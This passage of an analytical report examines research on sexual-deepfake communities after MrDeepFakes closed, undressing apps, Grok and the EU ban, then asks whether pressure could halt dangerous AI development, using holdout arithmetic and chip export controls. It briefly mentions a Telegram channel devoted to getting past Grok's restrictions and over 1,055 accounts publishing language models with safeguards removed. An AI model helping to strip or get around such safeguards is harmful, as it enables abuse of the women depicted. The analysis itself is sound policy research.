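Website A provides the best evidence, because its rules mean that nearly everything in the deepfake section shows a real person. Website B is harder to interpret because its "AI-generated" label also covers pictures of invented people, and there was no significant change under the two labels that refer more directly to real ones. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that some users may have stopped using those labels to avoid attention. That is possible, so Website B provides little evidence about NCII in either direction. Its AI posts also dipped slightly until mid-June before rising sharply, whereas people looking for a replacement for MrDeepFakes would probably have arrived in May.

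On 4chan, the researchers read the text of 1,000 posts that had started threads on the request board and judged that 86.1% asked for synthetic NCII. Users wanted strangers to undress someone in a photograph, for instance, or to put a face on another person's body. The 3,294 extra posts a week include replies, so not all were new requests. At the board's average of nearly 12 posts per thread, the rise would correspond to about 280 extra threads a week, of which perhaps 240 would be requests for synthetic NCII.

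### Problems with the 4chan result

4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, and the House voted three days after it came back. Activity on the request board and in its synthetic control did not return to the earlier trend until about 19 May. The synthetic control removes some of the distortion because the outage hit every board, but some would remain if people with unmet requests came back sooner than people who liked to browse cartoons.

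The p-value of 0.10 is weak too. The test ranked only ten boards, so 0.10 was the lowest value it could produce. If nothing unusual had happened, the request board would still have had a one in ten chance of coming first. Researchers usually look for a chance below one in 20. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro nevertheless mark the result as significant, as they do any result that reaches the lowest possible value.

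The gap was large and lasted for months, so it should not be ignored. But the evidence from 4chan could not establish much by itself, and should count only as support for the rise on Website A.

### Did the posts come from MrDeepFakes?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that regulatory pressure "primarily displaced activity across platforms". If so, activity on other platforms should have grown by about as much as MrDeepFakes lost.

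They report that MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts, or about 134 a week over its seven years. The rise on Website A alone was more than five times that. But the average understates how much posting the closure could have displaced, because MrDeepFakes grew mostly after 2021 and the count comes from data collected in 2023. The count is also hard to trace. They cite Han and colleagues for it, who report 42,986 videos and 43,350 forum posts.

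A fairer comparison uses MrDeepFakes' last years. The site had about 43,000 videos in November 2023 and over 55,000 when it closed, a net gain of roughly 155 a week. Its forum had gained about 150 posts a week between the two earlier studies of the site. If all these videos and posts had gone to Website A, they would explain about 300 of the extra 737 posts a week there. More than half of that increase would still need another cause, and so would the increases on Website B and 4chan.

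This calculation assumes that a post on one site is equivalent to a post on the other, which is doubtful. A MrDeepFakes upload was usually a finished video that took skill and many hours to make, while a post on Website A may contain a single picture or a link to somebody else's file. People who moved could have posted far more often than before, especially if they shared old videos they had saved.

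Counting contributors avoids part of this problem. An extra 111 newly active contributors a week for 23 weeks makes about 2,550, more than the 1,880 people who had uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes by late 2023. But the same person can be counted as newly active again after a two-month break, and some of the hundreds of thousands of MrDeepFakes account holders who only watched may have started posting once they had to look elsewhere. The only way to find out would be to follow individual users from one site to the other, which Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not do, and they chose not to identify anyone.

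Displacement is a particularly weak explanation for the requests on 4chan. Most of the people in the sampled requests appeared to be private individuals, and posters often described them as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. MrDeepFakes dealt mainly in celebrities, though its moderators let through deepfakes of other people. Users who lost access to videos of actresses had no obvious reason to start asking for nudes of people they knew.

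Better and easier tools probably caused much of the growth. About 72% of all posts in Website A's deepfake section date from the 48 weeks of the study, so the section was already growing very fast. The synthetic control consists of sections for ordinary pornography, so it can account for growth across the whole site but not for growth that affects only AI images. If image generators had improved in 2025 and Congress had done nothing, the deepfake section would still have grown faster than the others.

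### The rise before the vote

Activity in Website A's section rose above the predicted level in mid-March, and by mid-April the gap was obvious. MrDeepFakes was still open when the rise began, so its closure can't have started it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users were anticipating the Take It Down Act, or reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required many websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content by 16 March.

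As a check, they reran the analysis as if the event had happened on 16 March. The average gap barely changed, at 763 posts and 103 contributors a week, but the ratio for posts jumped from 79 to 635. They take this as evidence that the main result is robust, and it does confirm that the increase was real and lasting. But the jump in the ratio also suggests that the real break came in March, because the new date removed the first weeks of growth from the "before" period.

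Anticipation is an odd explanation for the rise in March, because people who expect a ban on publishing deepfakes have a reason to post fewer of them or hide better. Users might have expected MrDeepFakes to close and looked for an alternative early, but nobody has produced posts in which they say so. Improved tools would explain the rise even if users weren't following the bill.

The vote and the closure also came only a week apart, so the study can't separate their effects. The closure could have sent people to Website A while the new law scared some of them off, in which case the law reduced the abuse even though the total on Website A went up. Civitai's ban on models of real people followed on 22 May and may also have affected the figures. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that the passage of the Act "caused" an increase on Website B, but their method can't establish that, and they acknowledge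 elsewhere that they can't isolate individual effects.

The evidence against a general decline is stronger. Neither the loss of the largest site nor the certainty that the Act would pass visibly reduced posting on any of the three sites as a whole. This is less surprising given how the sites handle complaints. Website A seems to ignore removal requests and has no formal way to make them. Website B generally complies. 4chan explains how to file a request, but its threads usually disappear within days, often before anyone could act on one. The Act's removal duty may therefore work best on companies like Reddit and Meta, which already had rules against these images, and worst on a forum like Website A.

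The study also doesn't measure how many people watched. In July 2024 MrDeepFakes was one of the 10,000 most popular websites in the world, according to Han and colleagues, and anyone could watch its videos from the home page. Website A hides its deepfake section from people without an account. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro think the number of viewers probably grew along with the number of posts, but it could also have fallen, because a curious person who finds MrDeepFakes gone may not bother to register elsewhere. Fewer viewers would be an improvement for a woman in one of the lost videos, even if strangers were posting more pictures of other women.

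### What happened after other closures

Researchers have followed several other banned communities, and some did shrink. In 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked fat people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum. *You can't stay here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) found that more members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become more hateful. Hate speech therefore fell on Reddit as a whole, but the study did not cover other websites, where some of the people who left may have kept posting it.

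r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved to its own website after Reddit restricted and then banned it. Horta Ribeiro had studied that move with another group of researchers in *Do platform migrations compromise content moderation?* (2021), along with the move of r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers on their new sites than they had had on Reddit. Those who moved from r/The_Donald also showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation. This is close to what happened after the ban on r/deepfakes, when MrDeepFakes had less than a tenth of the old forum's peak activity for years but a more commercial and more sexual focus.

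Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment, is perhaps the closest parallel to MrDeepFakes, because several technology companies withdrew their services from it in 2022. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2024) describes weeks of interruptions, during which some members went to Telegram, before the forum came back online. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite this study as another example of displacement, but it also found that activity and traffic fell by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users left, compared with half of the core members.

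The clearest case of users moving to other sites comes from online sex advertising. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, a law against websites that assist sex trafficking, and two large advertising sites stopped operating within about two weeks. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022) found advertisements and visitors increasing within months on foreign sites outside the reach of American law. The 2022 study also found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Growth on the foreign sites doesn't prove that total activity fully recovered, but the unchanged arrests and violence don't suggest a large fall. Many advertisers depended on the sites for their income, so they had a stronger reason to find a replacement than someone who posted insults on Reddit.

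Casual users seem to be the ones a closure deters, and r/deepfakes had many of them in 2018. By 2025, fewer of MrDeepFakes' contributors were casual, since a small group of uploaders made almost all the videos. These uploaders could also move more easily than the members Reddit had banned, who needed someone to build a new site and persuade others to join it. Website A already had a busy deepfake section in 2025 and required only a free account.

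## Forums and paid undressing apps after the bans

By June 2025, MrDeepFakes had closed and Civitai had removed its models of real people. People who wanted fake nudes could still use general forums, private chat groups and paid undressing apps. Medeiros and colleagues studied two of the forums, 4chan and Reddit, from 9 June to 21 November 2025. They found hobbyists on 4chan teaching each other to run open models at home, and people on Reddit advertising paid apps in return for free credits.

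### How the researchers labelled the posts

The researchers followed one long-running 4chan discussion devoted to sexual images of real people. Whenever a thread reached the site's limit on posts, members opened another. The researchers collected 813 threads containing 282,154 posts. Only 391 users had chosen a name, and they wrote about 4% of the posts. On Reddit, the researchers collected 78,308 posts and comments by 17,386 accounts in six forums about AI-generated sexual content. They read the text but did not open the pictures.

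Two researchers labelled 400 of the 4chan posts by hand, and the team used those posts to build a program that labelled the rest. The labels recorded what each post did, such as sharing a picture or asking for one, and its author's role. The program found mentions of tools by searching for keywords. The team then tested the program on 200 posts not used to build it.

They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*), the share of the program's labels that were right, with recall (*R*), the share of the posts deserving a label that got it:

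F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The program scored 0.92 for tools, 0.85 for roles and 0.68 for actions. A program would score about 0.68 if 90% of the labels it applied were right but it missed 45% of the posts that should have had one. Medeiros and colleagues report that most errors were missed labels, so their raw counts are probably too low. Their percentages could be too high or too low, because the program can miss posts in both of the numbers being compared.

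### Open models on 4chan, paid apps on Reddit

Most of the 4chan posts were at least partly chat. About 29% came from people sharing images, 3.5% from people asking for something, and 1.3% from "educators", who answered technical questions or shared tools and guides. A post could count under more than one role.

Members preferred tools they could run themselves. About 90% of reactions to a shared LoRA file were positive, while 30% of reactions to links to paid undressing apps were negative. Guides in the discussion linked to 156 LoRA files imitating 141 famous women and no men. The guides therefore replaced very little of what Civitai had deleted, though members also passed files to each other.

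The program flagged 4,153 posts as referring to minors. Most involved adult celebrities portrayed as underage, or people close to 18. The researchers reported the discussion to the American clearing house for child abuse reports. The ten most influential named users had all written at least one flagged post about making images. The taboo on sexual images of children was evidently weaker here than in the early Discord group, which had banned them.

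The researchers searched Reddit for the names of 54 undressing apps and found them in 3,683 posts and comments, or 4.7% of the total. Two-thirds of the users who mentioned an app also posted a referral link, which could earn them free credits if someone else signed up or paid. One advertisement for an undressing bot received more than 380 replies containing such links, some probably from automated accounts. Only one of the 3,683 posts and comments mentioned consent.

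The two sites look different partly because the researchers studied them differently. They labelled everything in the 4chan discussion but searched Reddit only for undressing apps, so they would have missed Reddit users teaching each other to train models. Still, the undressing model mentioned most often on 4chan, with 1,049 mentions, had only 18 on Reddit. Paid undressing products appeared in 0.1% of the 4chan posts.

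The advertising on Reddit depended heavily on the credits. In October 2025, the operator of the most advertised app claimed the right to end rewards and remove credits from users' accounts. Mentions of the app then fell sharply, and most of the rest were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to other apps.

### Requests and teachers

On 4chan, only 983 of 26,523 requests (3.7%) received a reply containing a picture or a tool. Of the 17,702 requests to make a picture, 62 (about 0.4%) received such a reply. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that disappointed users may learn to make images themselves or pay for an app. On MrDeepFakes, where sellers competed for money, nearly all paid requests received a public reply.

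The true success rate on 4chan was probably higher than 3.7%. The count would miss pictures that members posted without linking them to the request or sent through another service. The program also labelled 3,625 posts as responses to requests, almost four times the number of requests the researchers counted as met. Some of these may have contained useful advice without a picture or a file.

Nearly all the requests that were visibly met were for something other than a new picture, so members seem to have been better at supplying tools than at making images to order. The low share of teaching posts is also misleading, because someone has to write a guide only once, and members linked to the same guides in every new thread. About 90% of the teaching posts were anonymous, which makes it hard to ban the people who wrote them. Removing the guides from the sites that host them may be more practical,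 and many guides had disappeared by the time the researchers submitted their paper.

Medeiros and colleagues also looked at how people began making images. Of the 391 named users, 172 posted images at some point. The researchers could see that 71 of these had at first only chatted or asked for things, and 40 of the 71 (56%) had been in contact with a teacher before they started making images.

This doesn't show that the contact mattered, because the researchers don't report how many of the other 219 named users had also been in contact with a teacher. If 123 of them (56%) had, contact wouldn't predict who goes on to make images. If only 22 (10%) had, the people who started making images would have been more than five times as likely as the others to have had that contact.

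Even a large difference could have other causes. People who post often are more likely to meet a teacher and more likely to share an image eventually, and people who have already decided to make images have a reason to ask for help. One user asked how to train a model, received a guide and later posted a first picture. The guide presumably helped, but the user already wanted to train a model before receiving it. A better test would compare newcomers who got answers to their technical questions with newcomers who asked similar questions and got no reply.

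The researchers add that 56% may be an underestimate, because some users had begun making images before June. But those users are missing from both the 40 and the 71, so including them could raise or lower the percentage.

### The rise in July and August

Mentions of tools on 4chan rose in July and August 2025 and then fell. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that Civitai's ban may have moved some of the sharing to 4chan, but their data begin 18 days after the ban, so they can't compare activity before and after it.

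The June data also cover only 22 days, so July's total would have been 41% higher than June's even if members had mentioned tools at the same rate every day. And any rise caused by the ban might have come in late May, before the data begin, when people were rushing to save the models.

Members' comments are better evidence of displacement. In July, one wrote that people had been making new private LoRA files since Civitai's ban, and asked for files of two celebrities that they could not find. So some of the activity had moved, but this member was finding it harder to get the files they wanted.

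### Private channels

Established members of the 4chan discussion wrote 8% of all posts, but 20% of the posts that mentioned the messaging app Telegram and a third of those that mentioned a more private messenger, which lets people register without identifying themselves. One member said they shared images on the more private messenger because they believed the law did not cover it, and another reserved more extreme images for it. Researchers who count public posts can't see this activity, so a fall in public posting may partly reflect a move into private groups.

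In South Korea, private channels had already become very large. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Telegram room with more than 220,000 members, where a bot turned a photograph of a woman into a sexual deepfake within seven seconds. Such bots charged as little as 2,000 won (about $1.50) for a picture and 13,000 won (about $10) for a video, usually took payment in cryptocurrency, and rewarded users for inviting others. The video price was far below the average for a custom video on MrDeepFakes, though the MrDeepFakes videos were probably longer and more elaborate.

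Other rooms brought together people from the same school, workplace or military unit. Members of some had to prove they belonged, for example with graduation photographs, before they could join. After journalists exposed these networks in 2024, reports identified victims at more than 500 schools. South Korea then banned possessing, buying and watching synthetic sexual images made without consent, as well as making them. Cha and colleagues write that Telegram's lack of cooperation limited what police could find out, and that the bots left few clues about who ran them.

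A customer could also become a supplier. In a case reported in 2021, a middle-school pupil paid someone for a deepfake of two 15-year-old girls, learned the method and made 177 deepfakes to sell on Telegram. One case can't show how common this is, but Medeiros and colleagues tried to measure the same change of role on 4chan.

### Which companies can refuse

An undressing app depends on many other businesses. Ding and colleagues divide the technologies behind non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) into 11 kinds. The people or companies responsible for each kind can refuse to take part, and most have done so at least once.

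| Technology | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|
| Training datasets | LAION withdrew its dataset after the report on child abuse images |
| Models | Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
| Apps and chatbots | X limited Grok's image feature to subscribers |
| Websites that show the images | Reddit closed r/deepfakes |
| Communities that teach people | A face-swap project banned people who asked for help with sexual videos |
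| Search engines | Google dropped that project from its results |
| Advertising platforms | Meta sued the company behind a network of undressing apps |
| App stores | Apple and Google removed dozens of undressing apps |
| Hosts for code and models | Civitai deleted models of real people |
| Other essential services | An unnamed provider left MrDeepFakes |
| Payment processors | A card processor left Civitai |

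How much each refusal matters depends on how easily an app can find a replacement, which the list does not show. Ding and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of 85 undressing websites by the publication Indicator. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Losing Google sign-in would be a nuisance, but a site can build its own sign-in page, whereas losing every major host would be harder to get around.

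App stores and card companies could do more, because the apps need ordinary customers. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in pictures or put them in bikinis. The apps had been downloaded 705 million times, though not necessarily for that purpose, and had earned $117 million, part of which went to Google and Apple. Both companies removed dozens of them after press coverage. Forty-seven state attorneys general had asked payment companies in 2025 to stop serving sellers of deepfake NCII, and search engines to stop directing people to them.

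Lawsuits have closed some sites. San Francisco's city attorney announced in June 2025 that ten sites had shut down, and Meta filed a lawsuit of its own the same month. But a customer who loses one app can quickly find another. When an app on Telegram disappeared in October 2025, Reddit users asked whether there was a backup. One recalled that a different app used to come back after being removed, and another posted a referral link to an alternative.

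### Grok

Unlike most undressing apps, Grok belonged to a large, well-known company and posted its pictures directly into replies on X, where the pictured woman's followers could see them. X put the image feature behind a paywall on 9 January 2026, about two weeks after the wave of sexualised images began. Meanwhile, a community had formed around Grok, a hosted tool, as thousands of people joined a Telegram channel devoted to getting past its restrictions.

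Ding and colleagues cite a rate of more than 6,700 sexualised images an hour for Grok. At that rate, Grok would make as many images in about 18 hours as the 4chan discussion had posts with pictures or videos in 165 days. The comparison is rough, since many Grok images showed women in bikinis rather than nude, and 4chan's members may have made many images that they never posted. Even so, a single hosted tool could produce images much faster than the forum's members posted them.

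Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. It could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). X had responded to the scandal by warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Ofcom was still publishing updates on the investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026).

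Apple's threat to remove Grok from the App Store may have put more immediate pressure on xAI than Ofcom's investigation did, but the threat was private, so outsiders can't tell how much effect it had.

### The new bans on undressing tools

The scandal also drew attention to smaller undressing services. Köver (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that members of the European Parliament started the campaign for a ban, but that Grok brought the issue the most publicity. The resulting EU ban, in force since 2 December 2026, applies to users of such tools as well as providers. The maximum fine is €35 million, or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher.

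Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that a general image generator needs adequate safeguards if people could foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make the banned images. The AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply. Someone who adapts an open model to undress people and offers the finished system may therefore break the law, but it is less clear whether publishing only a model's weights would. Köver adds that a person who removes an open model's safeguards becomes responsible for the modified version. This protects the original developer from liability for every later change, but police or regulators then have to find an anonymous modifier.

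Nine of the ten most visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the EU's ban began, according to Mantzarlis's *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026). The ten had received more than 38 million visits in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. The one that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026).

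Indicator's reporters uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight started undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main safeguard was to make users tick a box or dismiss a warning about consent. Using an invented person avoided harming anyone, but there is a slim chance that a site would have refused a picture of a real person. Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators test sites with photographs donated for the purpose.

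The ban's first day is weak evidence of how well it will work. National authorities and the EU's AI Office have to enforce it, and Germany's regulator has more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to Köver. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep undressing apps off their services, according to its announcement *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. These inquiries may produce results sooner than fines, because an operator abroad can ignore a fine but still needs a way to reach customers.

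Britain now has a 48-hour removal deadline like the one in the Take It Down Act, while the EU has no fixed deadline, according to Shultz and colleagues. In September, Ofcom (2026) told companies they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. Britain's new offence for tools that create child sexual abuse images may not cover a general undressing app.

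The 4chan discussion gives some idea of how people see the laws meant to deter them. In October 2025, a member asked whether anyone had been arrested under the Take It Down Act. Another said no and pointed out that people were still posting celebrity deepfakes every day. The exchange came before the guilty plea and arrests of spring 2026, so it doesn't show whether prosecutions have since made members more cautious.

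### Are open communities still central?

Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate no longer needs a forum to learn how to make one, because an undressing site will make it for them. Even in the 4chan discussion, before the Grok scandal, Grok accounted for 12.9% of model mentions, slightly more than Stable Diffusion at 11.7%.

But the paid sites may rely on open models. At least two of the sites that Indicator tested sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Ding and colleagues point out that most undressing apps don't disclose their models, and they know of no study that has traced them. If most apps use open models, the companies that release those models still have a large influence on the harm, even if few customers visit a forum. Some apps may also use variants made by hobbyists, in which case the forums would affect customers who have never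 heard of them.

Forums and home computers also suit people who want something a paid service might refuse or report. Medeiros and colleagues note that the American clearing house received more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of people trying to generate child sexual abuse material. When someone runs a model on their own computer, no service can report them.

A successful crackdown on paid apps would probably drive some customers to open models, which most would find harder to use. They would have to find a guide, set up the software and perhaps train a LoRA file, and people in the 4chan discussion rarely made pictures for those who asked. Many customers who now get a result within seconds of uploading a photograph would probably give up, though those with more skill or determination would be more likely to continue.

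## Would communities respond the same way to pressure over more dangerous AI?

The eight cases differ in who applied the pressure, what disappeared and how well anyone measured the result.

| Case | Who applied pressure | What they removed | What survived | Who complied | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/deepfakes, 2018 | Reddit and four other companies, after press reports | The main forum | The code and a successor site | An unknown number of members | Posts on the successor: about 9.5% of the old peak |
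| DeepNude and DeepFaceLab, from 2019 | Journalists, campaigners, GitHub | Both programs' official pages | Copies of DeepNude | DeepNude's maker; some developers who added filters | Repositories, but not users |
| A face-swap project's own rules | GitHub, Google, Discord | Help with sexual videos | The unfiltered program | The leaders, in part | The views of 11 members |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, 2022 | Stability AI | Most pornography in the training data | Version 1.5 | Few users retrained version 2, but most avoided it | 186 sexual variants, against 37,075 for version 1 |
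| LAION-5B, 2023 to 2024 | Stanford researchers, backed by criminal law | 2,236 links; Runway's page for version 1.5 | Downloaded copies; version 1.5 | LAION at once, Runway after eight months | Links removed |
| Civitai, 2025 | A card processor | At least 50,000 models of real people | More than 5,000 on Hugging Face | Civitai; Tensor.Art in part | Models that reappeared |
| MrDeepFakes, 2025 | An unnamed provider; perhaps reporters and Congress | The largest public site | Rival sites | The site's operators | Posts on three other sites, with a clear rise on one |
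| Forums and undressing apps, 2025 to 2026 | App stores, prosecutors, regulators, the EU | Dozens of apps and ten sites | Nine of the ten busiest sites on the first day of the EU's ban | Apple and Google; X in part | Posts, and whether sites were online |

### What the cases have in common

Organisations with a public address usually complied once a supplier or the law threatened something they needed. Hugging Face is the main exception, since it left up copies of both the Civitai models and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Individuals mostly ignored pressure, but DeepNude's anonymous programmer withdrew the app after a day of bad press, and roop's maintainer abandoned a popular program, though nobody had forced either of them to.

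Popular files remained available despite attempts to remove them, because every download was a complete copy. Services and communities were more fragile. When MrDeepFakes shut down, its community lost its guides, its sellers' reputations and years of technical answers.

Bans seem to have put off casual users more than committed ones. The largest known successor to r/deepfakes stayed small for about three years. The closure of MrDeepFakes in 2025 had no such visible effect, probably because people had easier tools and a busy alternative by then.

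Users also rarely rebuilt what they could get elsewhere. Nearly all of them avoided Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead of retraining it.

In none of the eight cases did anyone count the people who stopped.

### The inference to more dangerous AI

A pessimist could argue that asking people to stop developing dangerous AI models is futile. In eight years, no mixture of bans, filters, payment cut-offs and laws made everybody stop producing sexual deepfakes. People who work on open language models use the same hosts and often share a dislike of restrictions. By this reasoning, if governments asked them to stop developing models that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that could act beyond human control, some would carry on, and one such group may be enough for a disaster.

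Some people would very likely want to carry on. It is less clear whether they could build a more dangerous model without a large company's help, and deepfakes are a poor guide to what would happen if they did. Someone who keeps making deepfakes can hurt many women, but the total harm still falls when others stop. If 99 of 100 equally active makers stop, there are 99% fewer new images. But a single public copy of a model that gave real help with a weapon could serve everyone who wanted it, even if most developers had stopped.

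### The arithmetic of holdouts

Suppose *n* groups could each build a dangerous model, and each independently complies with a request to stop with probability *c*. The chance that all of them comply is *c* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *cⁿ*. The chance that at least one continues is therefore

1 − *cⁿ*

| Chance that each group complies | 5 groups | 50 groups | 500 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
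| 90% | 41% | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

If only five groups could build a model and each were 99% likely to comply with a halt, all five probably would. With 500 groups, at least one would almost certainly refuse, and each would have to be about 99.99% likely to comply to keep the chance of a holdout down to 5%. Persuasion can hardly achieve that, so a complete halt is realistic only while few groups can build the model.

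The chance of a holdout grows with time as well as with the number of groups. If five groups each decide once, at 99% compliance, the chance of at least one holdout is 5%. If they each decide afresh every year for ten years, they make 50 decisions, and the chance rises to 39%.

Reducing harm is a different problem. On average, *n*(1 − *c*) groups continue, or five out of 500 at 99% compliance. If every group would have done the same amount of harm, the total falls by 99% however many groups there are. Pressure on deepfake makers can therefore be worthwhile even though it will never stop them all.

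Some people do more harm than others, and those who comply are often the least active. On MrDeepFakes, 657 of the 1,880 uploaders had posted over 95% of the videos. If the other 1,223 had stopped, 65% of uploaders would have complied, but the site would have lost less than 5% of its videos.

The formula also assumes that each group decides alone. Suppose instead that all 500 groups follow one common decision, with a 99% chance that they all stop and a 1% chance that none do. The average number of holdouts is still five, so the average harm is the same, but the chance of a complete halt rises from under 1% to 99%. If the groups were equally likely to follow a common decision or decide separately, the chance of at least one holdout would be about 50%.

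A shared supplier can link decisions in this way, as card companies did when they pressured both Civitai and Tensor.Art. A treaty under which each side stops only if the others do might also link them. But groups can also imitate holdouts. A developer that sees a rival release a dangerous model may decide that its own restraint is pointless, so one release could lead to several more.

Groups also differ in how willing they are to stop. A complete halt can be no more likely than compliance by the most reluctant group, so 499 cooperative laboratories cannot make up for one that is determined to continue.

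### How many groups could build it

Training a new frontier model costs far more than anything hobbyists have paid for. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the most expensive training run now at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023. At $2 per processor-hour, the computing for the first Stable Diffusion would have cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

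A company also has to pay for the experiments before the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies that published their accounts before going public.

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs | Final runs, worked out from the share |
|---|---|---|---|
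| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

These figures bear on *n* because a company behind the frontier can copy what has already worked. It can read the leaders' papers, skip their failed experiments and train on answers from their models. Denain and Wu reasoned that such a company should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. The figures cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they don't settle the question. Z.ai's figure also leaves out hardware it owns. Still, MiniMax and Z.ai both developed competitive models with less than a twentieth of OpenAI's budget for research computing.

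That puts a near-frontier model within reach of a well-funded company or a government, but well beyond a Discord group. There is no agreed count of the groups that could train one. If there were ten, and each independently had a 99% chance of complying, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one did not comply. If each had a 90% chance of complying, that would rise to 65%. The number of such groups is also likely to grow. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training by 2030. This is only a loose guide to the number of groups, because one company can train several of these models, and by then a model of that size may be well behind the best.

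If any of these companies publishes its model's weights, anyone with modest skills can alter the model. At least 1,055 accounts have already published language models with the safeguards removed. If each independently had a 99% chance of complying with a request to leave a new model alone, the chance that all of them would comply is about one in 40,000. The groups able to train a dangerous model may be few enough for a halt to work, but too many could misuse a model once its weights were published.

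The gap between closed and open models shows how long that change might take. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyberattack skills at six to seven months in October.

Britain's AI Security Institute found something similar in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can't prepare a model for questions they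 have never seen, so the secret tests may be the better guide.

Open models may not match the next big advance on the same schedule. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether they will repeat the jump that two closed models made in April 2026. But a company that wanted to keep a dangerous ability from spreading could not count on more than a year.

The price of using a model is separate from the cost of training one, though the two are easy to confuse because news reports describe both as "AI is getting cheaper". In AISI's tests, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Lower prices let more people misuse existing models but don't enable them to train new ones.

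A model that might act beyond human control could cause harm even if its developer never published it, so counting only open developers would miss most of the problem. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, leave this danger out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. A halt would have to include the closed companies, which usually reach each new level of capability first. These companies resemble Civitai, a business with suppliers and a bank account, more than they resemble the anonymous members of 4chan.

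### Chips as a chokepoint

Someone can train a LoRA file of a colleague at home without anyone noticing, but frontier training is much harder to hide. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of building a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, and its owner needs lenders, builders, electricity and many thousands of advanced chips. Smaller developers are less conspicuous. If Z.ai had spent its $27 million on a single training run at $2 per processor-hour, it could have kept about 6,000 processors busy for three months. A chip supplier or cloud company would notice a customer of that size, but might not know what the customer was training.

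The United States has put pressure on Chinese developers by restricting their access to chips. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for arrangements that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Renting this computing power had let the companies use Nvidia chips without importing them, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Unnamed sources said the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing.

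That is a forecast made a week after the rule began, and it assumes a complete loss of access. Even if it is right, Moonshot would still build models, only more slowly. A delay is useful if others use the time to prepare, and it also keeps *n* lower for a while.

American AI companies have applied a second kind of pressure by making distillation harder, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic has said MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. The Business Times reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of better defences against distillation, and that the chip rule could delay the model into 2027.

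Moonshot and Z.ai both looked for ways around the pressure, much as deepfake makers had. Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Z.ai released GLM-5.4 instead of its delayed model. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match much larger models.

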